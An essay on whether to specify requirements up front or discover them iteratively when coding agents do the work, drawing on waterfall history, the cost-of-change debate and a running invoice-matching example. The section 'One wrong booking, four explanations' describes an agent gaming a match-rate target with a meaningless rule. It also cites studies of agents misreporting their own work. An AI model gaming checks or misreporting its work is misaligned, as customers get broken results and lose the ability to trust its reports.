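# Up-Front Specification and Iterative Requirements Discovery When Work Is Delegated to Fast AI Agents

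## What it means to specify work and to iterate on it

Requirements engineering is the part of software engineering that covers finding out what software must do for the people who ask for it, writing that down, and keeping the record current as needs change. Software engineers have argued for about fifty years about when to do this work. Some want to settle the requirements before anyone writes code, while others build a small part first, let people try it, and base the next requirement on what users notice.

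Coding agents, AI systems that read, write, run and correct code over many steps with little human intervention, have reopened the argument over up-front specification. They can turn a request that would once have taken a team two weeks into a running program in a morning. If wrong work is this quick to redo, a loose request may do no harm, because the customer can look at the result, say what is wrong and ask again. That depends largely on whether the customer can tell what is wrong by looking at the result.

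Suppose a small firm's clients pay by bank transfer, and once a week the bookkeeper ticks off the paid invoices against the bank statement. The owner asks a coding agent for a tool that matches bank payments to open invoices, and sets one target, "at least 95% of payments matched".

### Requirements, specifications and design decisions

The owner wants the list of open invoices to show who still owes money, so that reminders go only to those clients. The request reads like a description of a program, but its purpose lies outside any program. In *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997), a requirement is a condition on the environment, the part of the world that the software will interact with, and a customer can state it without mentioning the machine. Pamela Zave, who developed the framework with Jackson, writes that for requirements the environment is "the only thing".

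Software interacts directly with only a few parts of its environment and depends on how the rest behaves. In Jackson's example, passengers want a lift to stop at their floor, but the controlling software can only switch a motor and read a sensor. It succeeds because the sensor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car travels another 8 inches after the motor stops. If the software cuts the motor when the sensor comes on, the car stops a quarter of an inch short of the floor.

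Jackson writes the general relation as E, S ⊢ R, where R is the requirement, E is the facts about the environment that hold whatever the software does, and S is the specification, which describes behaviour only at the boundary between software and environment. The symbol ⊢ means that R must be deducible from E and S with no further knowledge of the world, so a programmer who has S can build the machine without knowing anything about lifts.

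For the matching tool, S might read: for each transfer in the bank file, find the open invoice with the same client and amount, and mark it paid. The requirement follows only if E includes the assumption that each transfer pays exactly one invoice. If a client who owes £400 and £650 sends a single transfer of £1,050, the program behaves as S describes. It finds no invoice for that amount and leaves both invoices open, so the firm sends reminders for two bills that the client has already paid. Jackson distinguishes this kind of failure, in which software may satisfy its specification and still give results that nobody intended, from ordinary programming errors.

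Practitioners use "specification" more loosely than Jackson does, to mean any written statement of requirements precise enough that someone else can build from it and judge the result by it. People also use the word this way when they write specifications for coding agents, which they can now do with dedicated tools.

A design decision, by contrast, concerns the program, such as whether it stores its records in a spreadsheet or a database, or compares amounts before names. *SWEBOK v4*, a guide to the software engineering body of knowledge, tests whether a statement is a functional requirement, meaning one about behaviour, by asking if it would still be needed on a computer with infinite speed, unlimited memory, no cost and no failures. The firm would still have to say that it wants to know who has paid, but it would have no reason to mention a database. Whether something is a requirement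 or a design decision also depends on the observer. An architect's choice of structure is a design decision to the customer but a requirement to the sub-team that must build one piece of it. Similarly, "use our existing database" is a requirement to the agent that receives it.

Customers also state solutions when they mean problems. The guide's remedy is to keep asking why something is a requirement until the answer is that the problem would otherwise remain. The customer asks for 95% because the bookkeeper has no time to match everything by hand, and the matching is needed because the firm must not chase clients who have paid. The requirement is to avoid chasing those clients, and the percentage is a rough stand-in for it.

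That percentage is an acceptance criterion, a condition the work must meet before the customer accepts it. According to *SWEBOK v4*, a quantified target is usually arbitrary, and often just what the client feels justified in requesting for the price. If the firm receives 200 transfers a month, 95% leaves ten for the bookkeeper, but a tool that left fourteen would still be worth having. A larger problem is that the criterion counts wrong matches as well as right ones. A wrong match probably does more harm than a missing one, because the bookkeeper checks the unmatched transfers and trusts the rest. Rewriting the criterion as test cases, with given inputs and expected outputs, would remove ambiguity, but according to the guide it would not by itself make the list of cases complete.

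*Glossary of Requirements Engineering Terminology* (Glinz, 2025) defines an increment as an addition to a system under development that extends, enhances or restructures what is there. In Scrum, a popular agile method, a team turns some of the waiting work into an increment during each sprint, a short period of fixed length, according to the *Scrum Guide* (2020). Increments matter for discovering requirements because somebody can try them out. Rework means changing or replacing finished work because it does not fit what the customer wants. Adding a monthly summary to the matching tool is an increment, while rebuilding its records so that one transfer can settle two invoices is rework, even if the customer asks for both in the same message.

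### Settling requirements first, or letting them emerge

*SWEBOK v4* distinguishes waterfall from agile processes by when the requirements are complete. A waterfall process goes through requirements, design, construction and testing in successive phases, and engineers expect a complete set of requirements at the end of the first phase. In an agile process, they expect requirements to be added, changed and dropped continuously, and the set is complete only when the project ends.

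There are good reasons to settle requirements before building. An engineer can check Jackson's entailment on paper. Once E is written down, the bookkeeper can see the assumption that each transfer pays one invoice, and can correct it before anybody has built anything. A written specification also matters more when an outside contractor does the building, when a wrong requirement would do serious damage, or when the people who know the reasons are likely to leave. *SWEBOK v4* observes that start-ups often treat requirements documents as overhead and later find that they must recover the requirements behind old features before they can judge a change.

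However, the same guide warns that users struggle to describe their own tasks and leave important information unstated. If the bookkeeper has never thought about combined payments, a longer interview may not bring them up, but a first run of the tool will.

The best-known statement of this second position is the *Manifesto for Agile Software Development* (Beck, Beedle and colleagues, 2001), which has seventeen signatories. PMI's *Disciplined Agile* describes it as a revolt against heavyweight, document-driven methods, whose users had become so absorbed in planning that they lost sight of the customer, though this is the winning side's account of its opponents. The manifesto ranks individuals and interactions above processes and tools, working software above comprehensive documentation, customer collaboration above contract negotiation, and responding to change above following a plan. It then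 says, in a sentence readers often skip, that the lower-ranked items also have value, and it does not forbid writing a specification.

Under the principles published with the Agile Manifesto, teams should welcome changes to requirements even late in development, and the best requirements "emerge" from teams that organise themselves. But the principles also require business people and developers to work together daily, preferably talk face to face, and deliver working software every couple of weeks to every couple of months. An agile team could manage with brief documents because its members could ask about anything the documents left out.

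Breaux and Singhal (2026), in *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering*, build on that dependence. They argue that agile methods relied on expert developers to make up for missing documentation, while agents need planning and detailed instructions at the start, so they see a shift back towards plan-driven work. One of their reasons is that implementation now takes little effort, which enthusiasts for loose requests use to support the opposite conclusion. Their claim is a prediction about practice and needs testing against experiments.

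### Between the request and the report

A coding agent consists of a language model and a harness, the program that lets the model act. Breaux and Singhal trace current agents to a loop of thought, action and observation. The model receives the request along with any files and instructions the harness supplies. It then plans the next step and calls a tool, for example to search files, make an edit or run a command. The harness executes the call and returns the output as text, which the model uses to generate the next step. If the output contains an error, the model can try something else. The loop ends when the model writes a closing message, usually a summary of what it has done, instead of calling another tool.

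For the matching tool, the agent might open a sample bank file, write a script, run it, find that 88% of payments match, loosen the comparison, run it again and report 96%. It has iterated several times, but only against a check it could run itself, without the bookkeeper judging any of the results. Agile developers, however, use "iteration" to mean a process in which a person who knows what is wanted judges each increment. Breaux and Singhal note that errors can also build up inside the agent's loop when wrong output from one step becomes the input to the next.

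The agile principles allowed two weeks to two months between requesting software and seeing it, and an agent can cut that to minutes for a small tool. People have adapted to the shorter wait. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 real sessions from 1,639 code repositories and reports that developers rarely give a complete specification at the start. They refine the request turn by turn and often change direction once they see what the agent has produced. The median session contained three user messages in the code editor Cursor and five in Claude Code, a command-line agent. Earlier work cited in the study found that users pushed back against the agent's output in 41% of turns.

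Some of the time a human developer spent building was useful, however. A developer who spends two weeks on invoice matching will probably ask the bookkeeper something on the second day. An agent also shortens only the building, so the client's combined transfer may still not arrive until the end of the quarter. Running last year's bank statements through the tool would reveal the case sooner, if somebody thinks to do this and checks the matches.

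### One wrong booking, four explanations

Suppose the agent reports that the tool has met its target. The bookkeeper opens it and finds the £1,050 transfer booked against the £400 invoice alone. The £650 invoice is still open and the client has received a reminder. Four different sequences of events could have led to this result.

One is specification gaming, which many papers call reward hacking, in which the result satisfies the stated request or its checks but not the purpose behind them. Suppose the agent's first version compared amounts and references and fell short of the 95% target. The agent then replaced the comparison with a rule that assigns every payment to the oldest open invoice, and the match rate rose to 100%. This is gaming even if the agent didn't intend to deceive anyone, because the rule has no merit apart from passing the check. Explaining combined payments to the agent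 won't fix this, because the next version can reach the same rate by another shortcut. The firm has to change the check, for instance by comparing the tool's matches with a month of payments that the bookkeeper matched by hand and kept from the agent.

An honest misunderstanding could produce the same code. Some firms put any money they receive from a client toward that client's oldest debt, and the agent may have understood "matched" that way from the start. Jackson used "payment" as an example of a word that means different things to different speakers, and even to one speaker at different times. Tang and colleagues found misread intent in 26.95% of the 16,118 breakdowns they extracted from their sessions, and in 44.10% of those cases the developer had left something consequential out of the request. One agent took a request for pagination to mean infinite scrolling when the developer wanted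 separate pages. Agents also misread their surroundings. *Failure as a Process* (2026) analyzed 1,184 failed agent runs and found that false premises triggered 30.7% of the decisive errors, more than any other cause. One agent saw a message that the program "sudo" was not installed and inferred that it lacked permission to act. The remedy for a misunderstanding is to state the meaning, or to have the agent check its assumption before building on it.

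If the owner did write that one transfer can cover several invoices, and the agent built only the simple case, then the job is incomplete and the specification needs no repair. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) has one failure label for behaviour that the agent was told about but never implemented, and another for logic that exists in the code but that the real interface never uses. The agent needs to finish the job, and the customer needs a way to notice that it hasn't, because its closing message may be wrong. Tang and colleagues found inaccurate self-reporting in 22.58% of breakdowns. Breaux and Singhal add that people trust text more as it becomes easier to read, whether or not it is valid, and agents write very readable summaries.

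A requirement may also be missing because nobody thought of it. The owner told the agent to match a payment to the older invoice whenever a client has two open, because clients had always paid in order. The agent did so, but now a client has paid two at once. The bookkeeper may have known that this client settles up quarterly and never thought to mention it. Requirements engineers call this tacit knowledge, and Breaux and Singhal point out that language models are poorly placed to supply it, since what people leave unwritten is largely missing from the training data. The firm has discovered a requirement, and it should add it to the specification and pay for the rework rather than blame the agent.

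Sometimes people request work before they know what they want. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) gives the invented example of a manager who asks a colleague to "look into" a client's account. The colleague writes a risk analysis. The manager replies that this is wrong but cannot say what would be right, and only after two more exchanges does the manager settle on a short summary for a meeting. Better wording could not have helped, because the manager did not yet know what to ask for. When someone knows what they want but asks for it ambiguously, one good question can solve the problem.

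In practice, some failures fall between gaming and misunderstanding. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (2026) defines one such case. The agent considers a choice that meets a requirement given what the task states, then commits to another that does not. It accepts the second choice because that choice meets the requirement under the agent's own premises at that moment, which can include conclusions found nowhere in the task. In the invoice case, the agent would note that a transfer might cover two invoices, then conclude that the firm surely prefers a simple ledger with one invoice per payment. This differs from misunderstanding because the agent did consider the right reading, and from gaming because no target gave it a reason to drop that reading.

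The firm needs the original request and the record of the agent's steps, as well as the finished tool, to tell these histories apart, and even then it is hard. Two researchers on Tang and colleagues' team independently labelled the causes of 100 breakdowns, using evidence quoted from the sessions, and agreed on 65%. Their categories do not include gaming as such, and the study counts only breakdowns that a developer noticed and objected to in the conversation. If a tool books every payment to the oldest invoice and reports 100%, such a study would not count it until somebody had checked the ledger.

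## The 1970 waterfall paper and what was made of it

Most histories trace the waterfall process to Winston Royce's nine-page conference paper, *Managing the Development of Large Software Systems* (1970). Royce had worked on software for planning spacecraft missions and analysing flights afterwards, and he presented the paper as a set of prejudices formed by that experience. The word "waterfall" does not appear in it. Some later writers blame him for the rigid sequence of phases now called waterfall, while others call him its first critic. He drew the sequence and warned against it, but the changes he proposed were mostly extra planning and paperwork.

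### Two boxes, then seven

Royce started with a diagram of two boxes, analysis and coding. He thought a team needed nothing more if the program was small and the people who built it would also run it. The invoice-matching tool is small enough, but the bookkeeper who runs it didn't build it. Larger systems need more steps, which customers don't want to pay for and developers don't want to carry out. Royce said managers should sell these steps to both groups and then enforce them.

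The next diagram, the famous one, shows seven boxes descending across the page: system requirements, software requirements, analysis, program design, coding, testing and operations. Another version adds arrows from each box back to the one before it. Royce hoped that a problem in one step would send the team back only one step, so that changes stayed small and the team always had a settled baseline to return to.

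Royce then drew what happened on real projects. Before testing, which comes near the end, the team has only calculated how fast the program will run and how much storage it will need. If the real program misses those limits, the team has to redesign it, because patching a few lines won't help. The new design may violate the requirements that everything else depends on. The project is then back where it started, and he expected an overrun of up to 100% in time or cost.

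The trouble Royce describes comes from a computer that is too slow or too small. Nobody has changed their mind about what they want, and nobody has failed to mention a fact about clients, as happened with the bookkeeper's combined transfer. People who cite Royce in arguments about discovering requirements are using a warning about a different problem.

They also tend to quote only the half of a sentence in which Royce wrote that the approach "is risky and invites failure". The sentence opens with "I believe in this concept", and a little later he calls the approach "fundamentally sound". Leanpub's *Who's Afraid of The Big Bad Waterfall?*, a book chapter on the paper's reception, infers that the warning applies to the plain sequence and the praise to the version with arrows going back. That reading is a bit too simple, because the warning comes straight after Royce's discussion of the arrows,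 and the diagram that explains it shows problems travelling back further than one step. He seems to have thought the sequence was right but would fail without additions.

### Royce's five remedies

Royce made five additions to the sequential process. The earliest is a preliminary design stage, in which program designers allocate storage and running time while the requirements are still rough, even at the risk of being wrong. If the computer can't do the job, the team finds out early enough to redo the requirements.

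Royce also demanded far more documentation than programmers would write if left alone. He expected a 30-page specification to be enough for buying $5 million of hardware, but wanted well over a thousand pages for $5 million of software. When he reviewed a project whose documents were in serious default, he recommended replacing its managers and stopping all other work until the documents were acceptable. Royce argued that a designer who has to write things down can't claim to be 90% finished month after month. With good documents, someone other than the author can find a mistake in the program, and people who didn't build the system can run and change it.

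If a program was the first of its kind, Royce wanted the team to build it twice and give the customer the second version. On a 30-month project, the first version, a pilot that today's developers would call a prototype, might take 10 months. The team would use it to settle questions of timing and storage by experiment, because Royce considered human judgement of such things "invariably and seriously optimistic".

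For testing, he advised using specialists who had not designed the program, having a second person read every piece of code, and exercising every logic path at least once. Finally, he wanted to involve the customer, because he had noticed that people interpret a design differently even after they have agreed on it. He set three points between the requirements and delivery at which the customer would contribute, but he wanted this involvement to be formal, so that the customer "has committed himself" before delivery. This is closer to signing off a plan than to trying an increment and asking for something different.

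Royce's son Walker later said that his father had always supported iterative, incremental and evolutionary development. He may well have done so in conversation, but the paper itself recommends one pilot version followed by one delivered version, with heavy documentation throughout. The Leanpub chapter correctly points out that the pilot repeats only the design and building steps, not the requirements. The preliminary design does, however, give the team a chance to reopen the requirements.

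### SAGE, and a name for the sequence

Herbert Benington described software development in stages before Royce did. His *Production of Large Computer Programs* (1956) explains how MIT's Lincoln Laboratory produced the programs for SAGE, the American air-defence system. The work had nine phases: an operational plan, three levels of specification, coding, two rounds of testing, a shakedown in the real environment, and evaluation. Benington estimated that a program of 100,000 instructions would produce 15,000 pages of paper, 8,500 of them in the phases before coding. He reported that people still found inconsistencies during coding and had to go back to the specifications.

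In 1983 a history journal reprinted Benington's paper, and he added a foreword saying what he had left out: the laboratory had started on the big program only after building an experimental prototype of 35,000 instructions, which twenty people understood in detail. He had since read descriptions of top-down programming in which a team finishes its specifications before writing any code. He called this attitude "terribly misleading and dangerous" and compared it to specifying a rocket engine before anyone has measured how liquid hydrogen burns.

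He thought the worst mistake on SAGE had been the jump from 35,000 instructions to more than 100,000. He would instead have moved the small program to the new computer almost unchanged and let it grow, which he estimated would have halved the cost. He was writing more than 25 years later and gave no calculation for this estimate. In the same foreword, he credited the project's relative success to engineering discipline, including documentation, carefully policed interfaces and independent testing.

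Bell and Thayer (1976), two engineers at TRW, the defence contractor where Royce also worked, introduced the name "waterfall" in *Software Requirements*. They credited Royce with the concept, called his paper excellent, and linked it to military standards that already prescribed a descending series of requirements documents. They meant the word as praise. A disciplined sequence looked like progress compared with the typical project they described, where nobody had agreed a baseline of requirements or documented the design, and programmers decided such things as they went along and told each other informally.

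However, Bell and Thayer's own data show how hard it is to complete a requirements document before building. In a class at UCLA, one team of students wrote 48 pages of requirements for a student-employment system, and another team designed the system from them. Senior TRW staff thought the document was better than most. The designers still recorded 32 problems in it, and their instructor, the software engineer Barry Boehm, put the real number above 50. Bell and Thayer concluded that engineers needed better techniques for writing requirements, but they did not suggest building something first to see what the document had missed.

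According to the Leanpub chapter, which traces citations through Google Scholar, Royce's paper stayed almost unknown until Boehm had it reprinted in 1987, and nearly everyone who cited it before then worked at TRW. Citations don't record what managers read or passed around, but it seems more likely that the paper supplied a picture of an existing practice than that a misreading of it created the practice.

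### What the defence standards demanded

In June 1985 the Department of Defense's *Defense System Software Development* (DOD-STD-2167) set out six phases for contractors, from requirements analysis to testing each complete software item. In the first phase, the contractor had to define a "complete set" of requirements and present them at a formal review. Once the contracting agency approved them, they became a baseline, a set of documents formally fixed at a specific time. Contractors had to work top-down unless the agency approved another method.

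Yet the same standard allowed several iterations of this cycle to run at once, each producing a different version of the software. It called this "evolutionary acquisition" and "incremental build", and stated that phases within an iteration typically overlap. Agencies could drop whatever a given purchase didn't need. Every iteration, though, began when somebody allocated written system requirements to the software or revised them.

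Two years later a Pentagon advisory task force, chaired by the well-known software engineer Frederick Brooks, criticized these rules (Defense Science Board, 1987). The task force wrote that the standard and the older Directive 5000.29 codified the best thinking of 1975. Engineers had since learned that setting requirements is the hardest part of the work and needs iteration between designers and users, ideally with a prototype that users can operate. The task force believed that the directive "essentially forbids" this way of working and that the draft revision of DOD-STD-2167 still reinforced a "specify-then-build approach".

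Its executive summary proposed a remedy milder than the criticism. The department would pay competing contractors for their time to work out the specification and an early prototype. Once the specification had settled and the prototype had validated it, a single construction contract would be "appropriate". Brooks's task force still wanted a specification before the main construction, but wanted users to test it first through a prototype.

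The revised standard, the Department of Defense's *DOD-STD-2167A*, appeared in February 1988. Its foreword states that it is not intended to "specify or discourage" a particular method, and gives rapid prototyping as an example of what a contractor might choose. In 1994 the department replaced it with *MIL-STD-498*, which was meant to be more compatible with incremental and evolutionary development and more flexible about documents. The new standard also states that when a contractor develops a system in several builds, the requirements may not be fully defined until the last one.

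Practice changed more slowly than the standards. In 2018, SpaceNews reported that most defence programs still completed requirements, development and testing in sequence. The Defense Innovation Board (2019), another advisory body, wrote that the 1987 report "pretty much said it all" and that little seemed to be changing. Something besides the wording of the standards must have kept the sequence in place. Brooks had suspected the procurement process, in which an agency specifies a system, collects bids, has the winner build it and then installs it. Bidders need a document before they can name a price, and changing the software engineering standards does not remove that need.

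### The projects that iterated anyway

*Iterative and Incremental Development* (2003), by Craig Larman and Victor Basili, describes many teams that worked in iterations during the same decades. Programmers on Project Mercury, NASA's first crewed spaceflight programme, used half-day iterations and wrote tests before each small addition. In 1972 an IBM division began the command and control system for the first Trident submarine, a program of more than a million lines of code. The team built it in four iterations of about six months each, under a contract with a penalty of $100,000 for each day of delay. Another IBM team delivered a navy helicopter-to-ship weapon system in 45 monthly iterations, and Harlan Mills, who worked at the division, wrote that every delivery was on time and under budget.

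The space shuttle's main flight software went through 17 iterations over 31 months because the requirements kept changing during development. Its engineers sounded almost apologetic, describing the waterfall as the "ideal" life cycle and explaining that they had applied it to small pieces of the software, one after another.

Larman and Basili openly favour iterative development, and they mostly list successes, often in the words of people who took part. Without a list of iterative failures, nobody can work out a success rate from their history. They also cite a review of defence projects worth $37 billion, 75% of which failed or never went into use, but they give no matching figure for iterative projects. In one place they sharpen a quotation. The Defense Science Board wrote that setting the requirements needs iteration between designers and users, and in their version a bracketed word makes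 this a statement about development as a whole. (A later part of the board's report, which they also quote, does recommend putting a minimal version into use and growing it from there.)

Large contractors did build life-critical defence systems in increments when the waterfall was supposedly the standard method. Some also combined increments with long specifications. The Trident team wrote a substantial specification before it started, and so did TRW's engineers on a $100 million missile-defence project that they built in five iterations.

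### Did anyone recommend it, and did anyone have to follow it?

A 2003 web essay quoted in the Leanpub chapter claims that no competent expert ever favoured the waterfall and that reformers coined the word to make older methods look silly. The second claim is wrong, since Bell and Thayer used the word approvingly in 1976. The first depends on what "waterfall" means. If it means never returning to an earlier phase, supporters are hard to find. Royce drew arrows going back, Benington's coders reopened their specifications, and DOD-STD-2167 let phases overlap. But if it means completing the requirements before building, its supporters include Bell and Thayer, and the shuttle engineers thought it ideal even though they couldn't follow it.

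The opposite claim is that the government in effect forced contractors to use the waterfall. Larman and Basili write that DOD-STD-2167 required a strict single pass through the phases. The text of the standard doesn't support this, since it includes a paragraph on incremental builds. They also report a conversation in which the standard's principal creator said he regretted making it so strict and had not heard of iterative development at the time. This is odd, because the standard describes several iterations running at once. He may have thought of an iteration as a new version with its own requirements document, rather than as a way to find out what users need.

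Still, contractors had a reason to follow the default of a complete requirements document and then a formal review, because departing from it required tailoring, a waiver or an agreed alternative. Similar pressure existed before 1985. Carolyn Wong wrote that the team on an air-defence project that ran from 1977 to 1980 adopted the waterfall model because defence standards guided its work. The team then found the model unrealistic and had to develop incrementally.

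On this evidence, procurement pushed contractors to settle requirements first, and the task force's complaint about Directive 5000.29 suggests that it also discouraged early prototypes. But the claim that contractors had to deliver everything in one pass goes too far.

### Sequence, documentation and freedom to revise

When people call a project "waterfall" today, they may mean that the team settles all its requirements before building, writes long documents, or forbids changes to requirements after approval. A team can choose each of these without the others. The Trident engineers wrote a great deal at the start, but they built in four increments and let some requirements evolve. The SAGE programmers had working code before they wrote their thousands of pages of specifications. Brooks's task force planned to let users and designers revise the specification freely while they had only a prototype,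 and much less freely once construction began. Bell and Thayer's typical project had hardly any documents, but its customers still didn't see a working increment every month.

The owner of the small firm has the same choices with a coding agent. Suppose the owner writes five pages about how clients pay, has the agent build only the simple case of one transfer per invoice, and rewrites two of the pages after the bookkeeper has tried it. That is a lot of documentation for a small tool, but the work is incremental and the requirements are open to change. Another owner might type one sentence, accept whatever comes back, and refuse to pay for any changes. This owner has written almost no specification but has still fixed the requirements before seeing anything work. Critics who say that writing specifications for agents brings back the waterfall therefore need to check whether owners revise the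 specification after the first run, rather than judge by its length.

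## The cost of late changes and the argument from cheap rework

Besides the pressure from procurement, engineers had an economic reason to settle requirements before building. They believed that a mistake costs more to correct the longer it stays in the software, and a widely copied graph seemed to prove it. Extreme Programming, an early agile method, is based on the opposite belief that a team can keep late changes cheap. People who give loose requests to coding agents go further and assume late changes cost almost nothing.

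### Boehm's curve and the figures behind it

The best-known version of the graph, in Barry Boehm's *Software Engineering Economics* (1981), plots the relative cost of fixing an error against the phase in which the team fixes it. For large projects, the cost rises about a hundredfold before the software is delivered. According to a 2004 NASA paper's summary of Boehm's figures, a requirements error that costs 1 unit to fix during the requirements phase costs 5 during design, 10 during coding and 50 during testing.

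The usual explanation is that later work builds on earlier work. McConnell (2001) pointed out in *An Ounce of Prevention* that changing one sentence of a requirements document can mean changing hundreds of lines of code and dozens of test cases. The highest published ratio he had seen was 50 to 200 times, for requirements errors that reached users. In the invoice-matching tool, the assumption that each transfer pays one invoice is one line of the specification, but after a year of use, the record format, the matching rule and the reminder letters all depend on it.

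But the evidence for the curve is thin. *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) traced the graph to four studies of large systems from the 1970s, at IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs. None published its data points, and two didn't make clear whether cost meant hours of work or money. Nearly every later citation led back to Boehm's book. The NASA paper listed nine sets of figures as if they all came from studies, but only Boehm's came from real project data, and four were fictitious examples.

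While researching a book on the folklore of software engineering, the software consultant Laurent Bossavit went through the original sources and concluded that the evidence for the curve "just isn't up to any reasonable standard", as quoted in TechWell's *What Does It Really Cost to Fix a Software Defect?* (2013). According to the same article, one of the studies Boehm cited had found a two-to-one ratio in the opposite direction. The online research notes *Rubric* trace another set of figures, from 1975, in which a design change cost $977 during coding and $7,136 during testing. A later analysis added a figure of $14,655 for one more phase, which was extrapolated rather than measured.

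The curve could still be right despite its poor sourcing, but the other reports that Menzies and colleagues found disagree about how much more late fixes cost. Toshiba engineers reported that on large projects a fix after delivery cost 137 times as much as an early one, and IBM engineers reported 117 times as much. At NASA's Johnson Space Center, fixing certain non-critical defects took 1.2 hours early in a project and 1.5 hours late.

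Boehm had never claimed that one ratio fits every project, and his 1981 graph included a flatter line for small ones. In *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List*, Boehm and Basili (2001) kept the hundredfold figure for fixes after delivery but added the word "often", and put the ratio for small, non-critical systems at about five to one. They also wrote that good architecture can lower the ratio even on large critical systems by confining most fixes to small modules.

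Their article also separates avoidable rework, which they estimated at 40 to 50 percent of a typical project's effort, from unavoidable rework. Boehm and Basili argue that when users learn what they want from a prototype, managers shouldn't count the resulting change as a defect. A high ratio makes an early answer valuable, but it doesn't mean that anyone can give one yet.

### Beck's forty-five minutes

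Kent Beck, who developed Extreme Programming with a few colleagues, learned about the curve as a student. In *Extreme Programming*, Beck (2000) recalls a professor who said that fixing a mistake cost $1 during requirements and that the cost rose tenfold with each phase, reaching $100,000 in production. Beck decided to make all his big decisions as early as possible, and he still considers that the rational response to such a curve.

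Beck's counterexample comes from a system for managing life insurance contracts. The system allowed each transaction to have several debits and several credits, but he couldn't remember ever seeing one that did, and he began to suspect that this basic requirement was wrong. A query confirmed that all 300,000 transactions had exactly one of each. Beck and a partner changed how the program stored transactions, without changing how the rest of the program used them, ran about 1,000 tests, and converted the stored data. The work took 45 minutes, and there were no errors in the log the next morning. Beck estimates that the same correction would have taken five minutes two and a half years earlier, so the time required had risen about tenfold instead of many thousandfold.

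If the curve is this flat, Beck argues, teams should put off decisions until they need them, and put off the biggest ones longest. They will know more by then, and may find that they never need the feature. His 1999 book calls the flat curve "the technical premise for XP" and concedes that a steep one would make the method impossible, as quoted in O'Reilly's *Does the Cost of Fixing Software Increase over the Project Life Cycle?*

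In *Cheap Changes*, Ganssle calls the idea that these practices make changes cheap "claptrap" and cites decades of research against it, though much of that research probably comes from the same few studies. Agile Modeling's *Examining the Agile Cost of Change Curve* is more favorable to Beck but notes that he relied on his own anecdotes.

The insurance story is also an unusually easy case. The mistake was building in flexibility that nobody used, so the old records contained everything the new format needed. By contrast, if the invoice tool has stored one invoice per payment for a year, somebody has to go back to the bank statements and work out which invoices each combined transfer was meant to pay. Beck's users had also received correct results all along, and he found the fault only because he happened to wonder about it.

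Beck wrote only that teams can flatten the cost-of-change curve "under certain conditions", and listed his own: a thorough set of tests, pair programming, constant small improvements to the design, suitable tools, and a team willing to change things. The method also requires a customer who sits with the programmers full-time and specifies tests for each feature. If customers won't cooperate, Beck (1999) writes in *Embracing Change with Extreme Programming*, the programmers "simply don't go ahead based on their own guesses". A coding agent given a one-sentence request usually does go ahead, so Beck's argument gives little support for making such a request and then leaving the agent to work alone.

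### A test on 171 projects

Menzies and colleagues also tested the curve on newer data from 171 projects run between 2006 and 2014. The developers logged their working time in minutes and recorded the phases in which each defect arose and was removed. The researchers divided the time spent on each removal task by the number of defects it removed, then checked whether defects took longer to fix when more phases had passed since they arose.

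Defects mostly didn't take significantly longer to fix when they were found later. A requirements defect took a median of 13 minutes to fix in a requirements review, 10 minutes in unit testing (tests of single pieces of code), 33 minutes when developers combined the pieces, and 24 minutes in system testing, but the times varied so much that these differences weren't statistically significant. Delay made a significant difference only for defects from the planning phase, which took 8 minutes to fix in a requirements review and three times as long, 24 minutes, in unit testing. The largest increase was also threefold among the slowest tenth of fixes, where a steep increase ought to be easiest to see.

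Wilson (2021), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, accepted the result after teaching the curve for over twenty years. The result is good evidence against a steep rise in the time needed to fix defects during development on small, well-run projects. But every team in the sample used the Team Software Process, in which developers review their own work and then each other's at every stage. The teams removed 44% of defects before coding began, so these projects don't show what happens if nobody writes or checks requirements. The calculation also divides each task's time equally among its defects, which can hide one slow fix among several quick ones.

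For the invoice tool, the main gap is that the data stop at delivery. They cover the hours a developer spends on a correction, but not what happens when clients receive reminders for bills they have paid. Menzies and colleagues reply that the older studies found steep increases even before delivery, so similar increases should have appeared in their own data. This is a fair answer to the older studies, but the data still don't measure the harm a fault does while people are using the software.

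### Five premises

Mountain Goat Software's *The Cost of Change Curve Is Outdated* treats Beck's slogan "embrace change" as an economic argument: if change costs little enough, a team can afford to keep learning. The cheap-rework argument applies this to agents. It concludes that a customer can safely leave the specification loose, and it needs five premises:

1. Agents can change finished work cheaply.
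2. When somebody reports a fault, the agent repairs all of it.
3. The signal that drives each new iteration, such as a test result or a complaint, tracks what the customer wants.
4. Early mistakes leave little behind after the repair.
5. Somebody who knows what is wanted looks at the work often enough.

Fast rework alone isn't enough, even when an agent can rewrite the whole program in a morning. The agent might change the matching rule to handle combined transfers but forget the reminder letters. The match rate might rise because the tool is booking more payments to the wrong invoices. Wrong bookings might stay in the ledger after the agent has corrected the code, or the bookkeeper might not open the tool until the end of the quarter.

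### Half a million lines in eleven days

The best evidence that agents can change finished work quickly is the May 2026 translation of Bun, a widely used program for running, testing and packaging JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, had written it in Zig, in which programmers manage memory by hand, and he was tired of the crashes and memory leaks that resulted. Rust's compiler rejects many of the mistakes that cause them. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents translated all 535,496 lines in 11 days, with about 64 working at once at the peak.

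Sumner first spent about three hours with the model working out how to express Zig patterns in Rust, and had it record the answers in a guide. He then tried the process on three of the 1,448 files. For each file, one agent wrote the translation, two others looked for faults in it, and another applied their corrections. The agents later fixed about 16,000 compiler errors and then worked through the failing tests. Sumner merged the new version after it passed Bun's entire existing test suite on six platforms, including about 60,000 tests on Linux.

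At list prices, the model cost about $165,000. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year, during which they couldn't have improved anything else. He has a stake in both his praise and his estimate because he works for Anthropic, which makes the model and bought Bun in December 2025. But people do use the program. Sumner reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has run on the Rust version since June, and Willison (2026) found traces of the Rust version in his copy of Claude Code.

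However, this rework was unusual because nobody had to discover a requirement. The new program had to behave like the old one, and an agent that was unsure what a function should do could read the original. The old code served as a specification of more than half a million lines. The team also already had acceptance tests, which could check either version because they were written in a third language, TypeScript. The developer Mitchell Hashimoto, quoted by Willison, concluded that Bun could now move to almost any language "in roughly a week or two". He may be right, but the choice of language is a design decision. The owner of the invoice tool needs to change what the program does, and has no older version that does it correctly.

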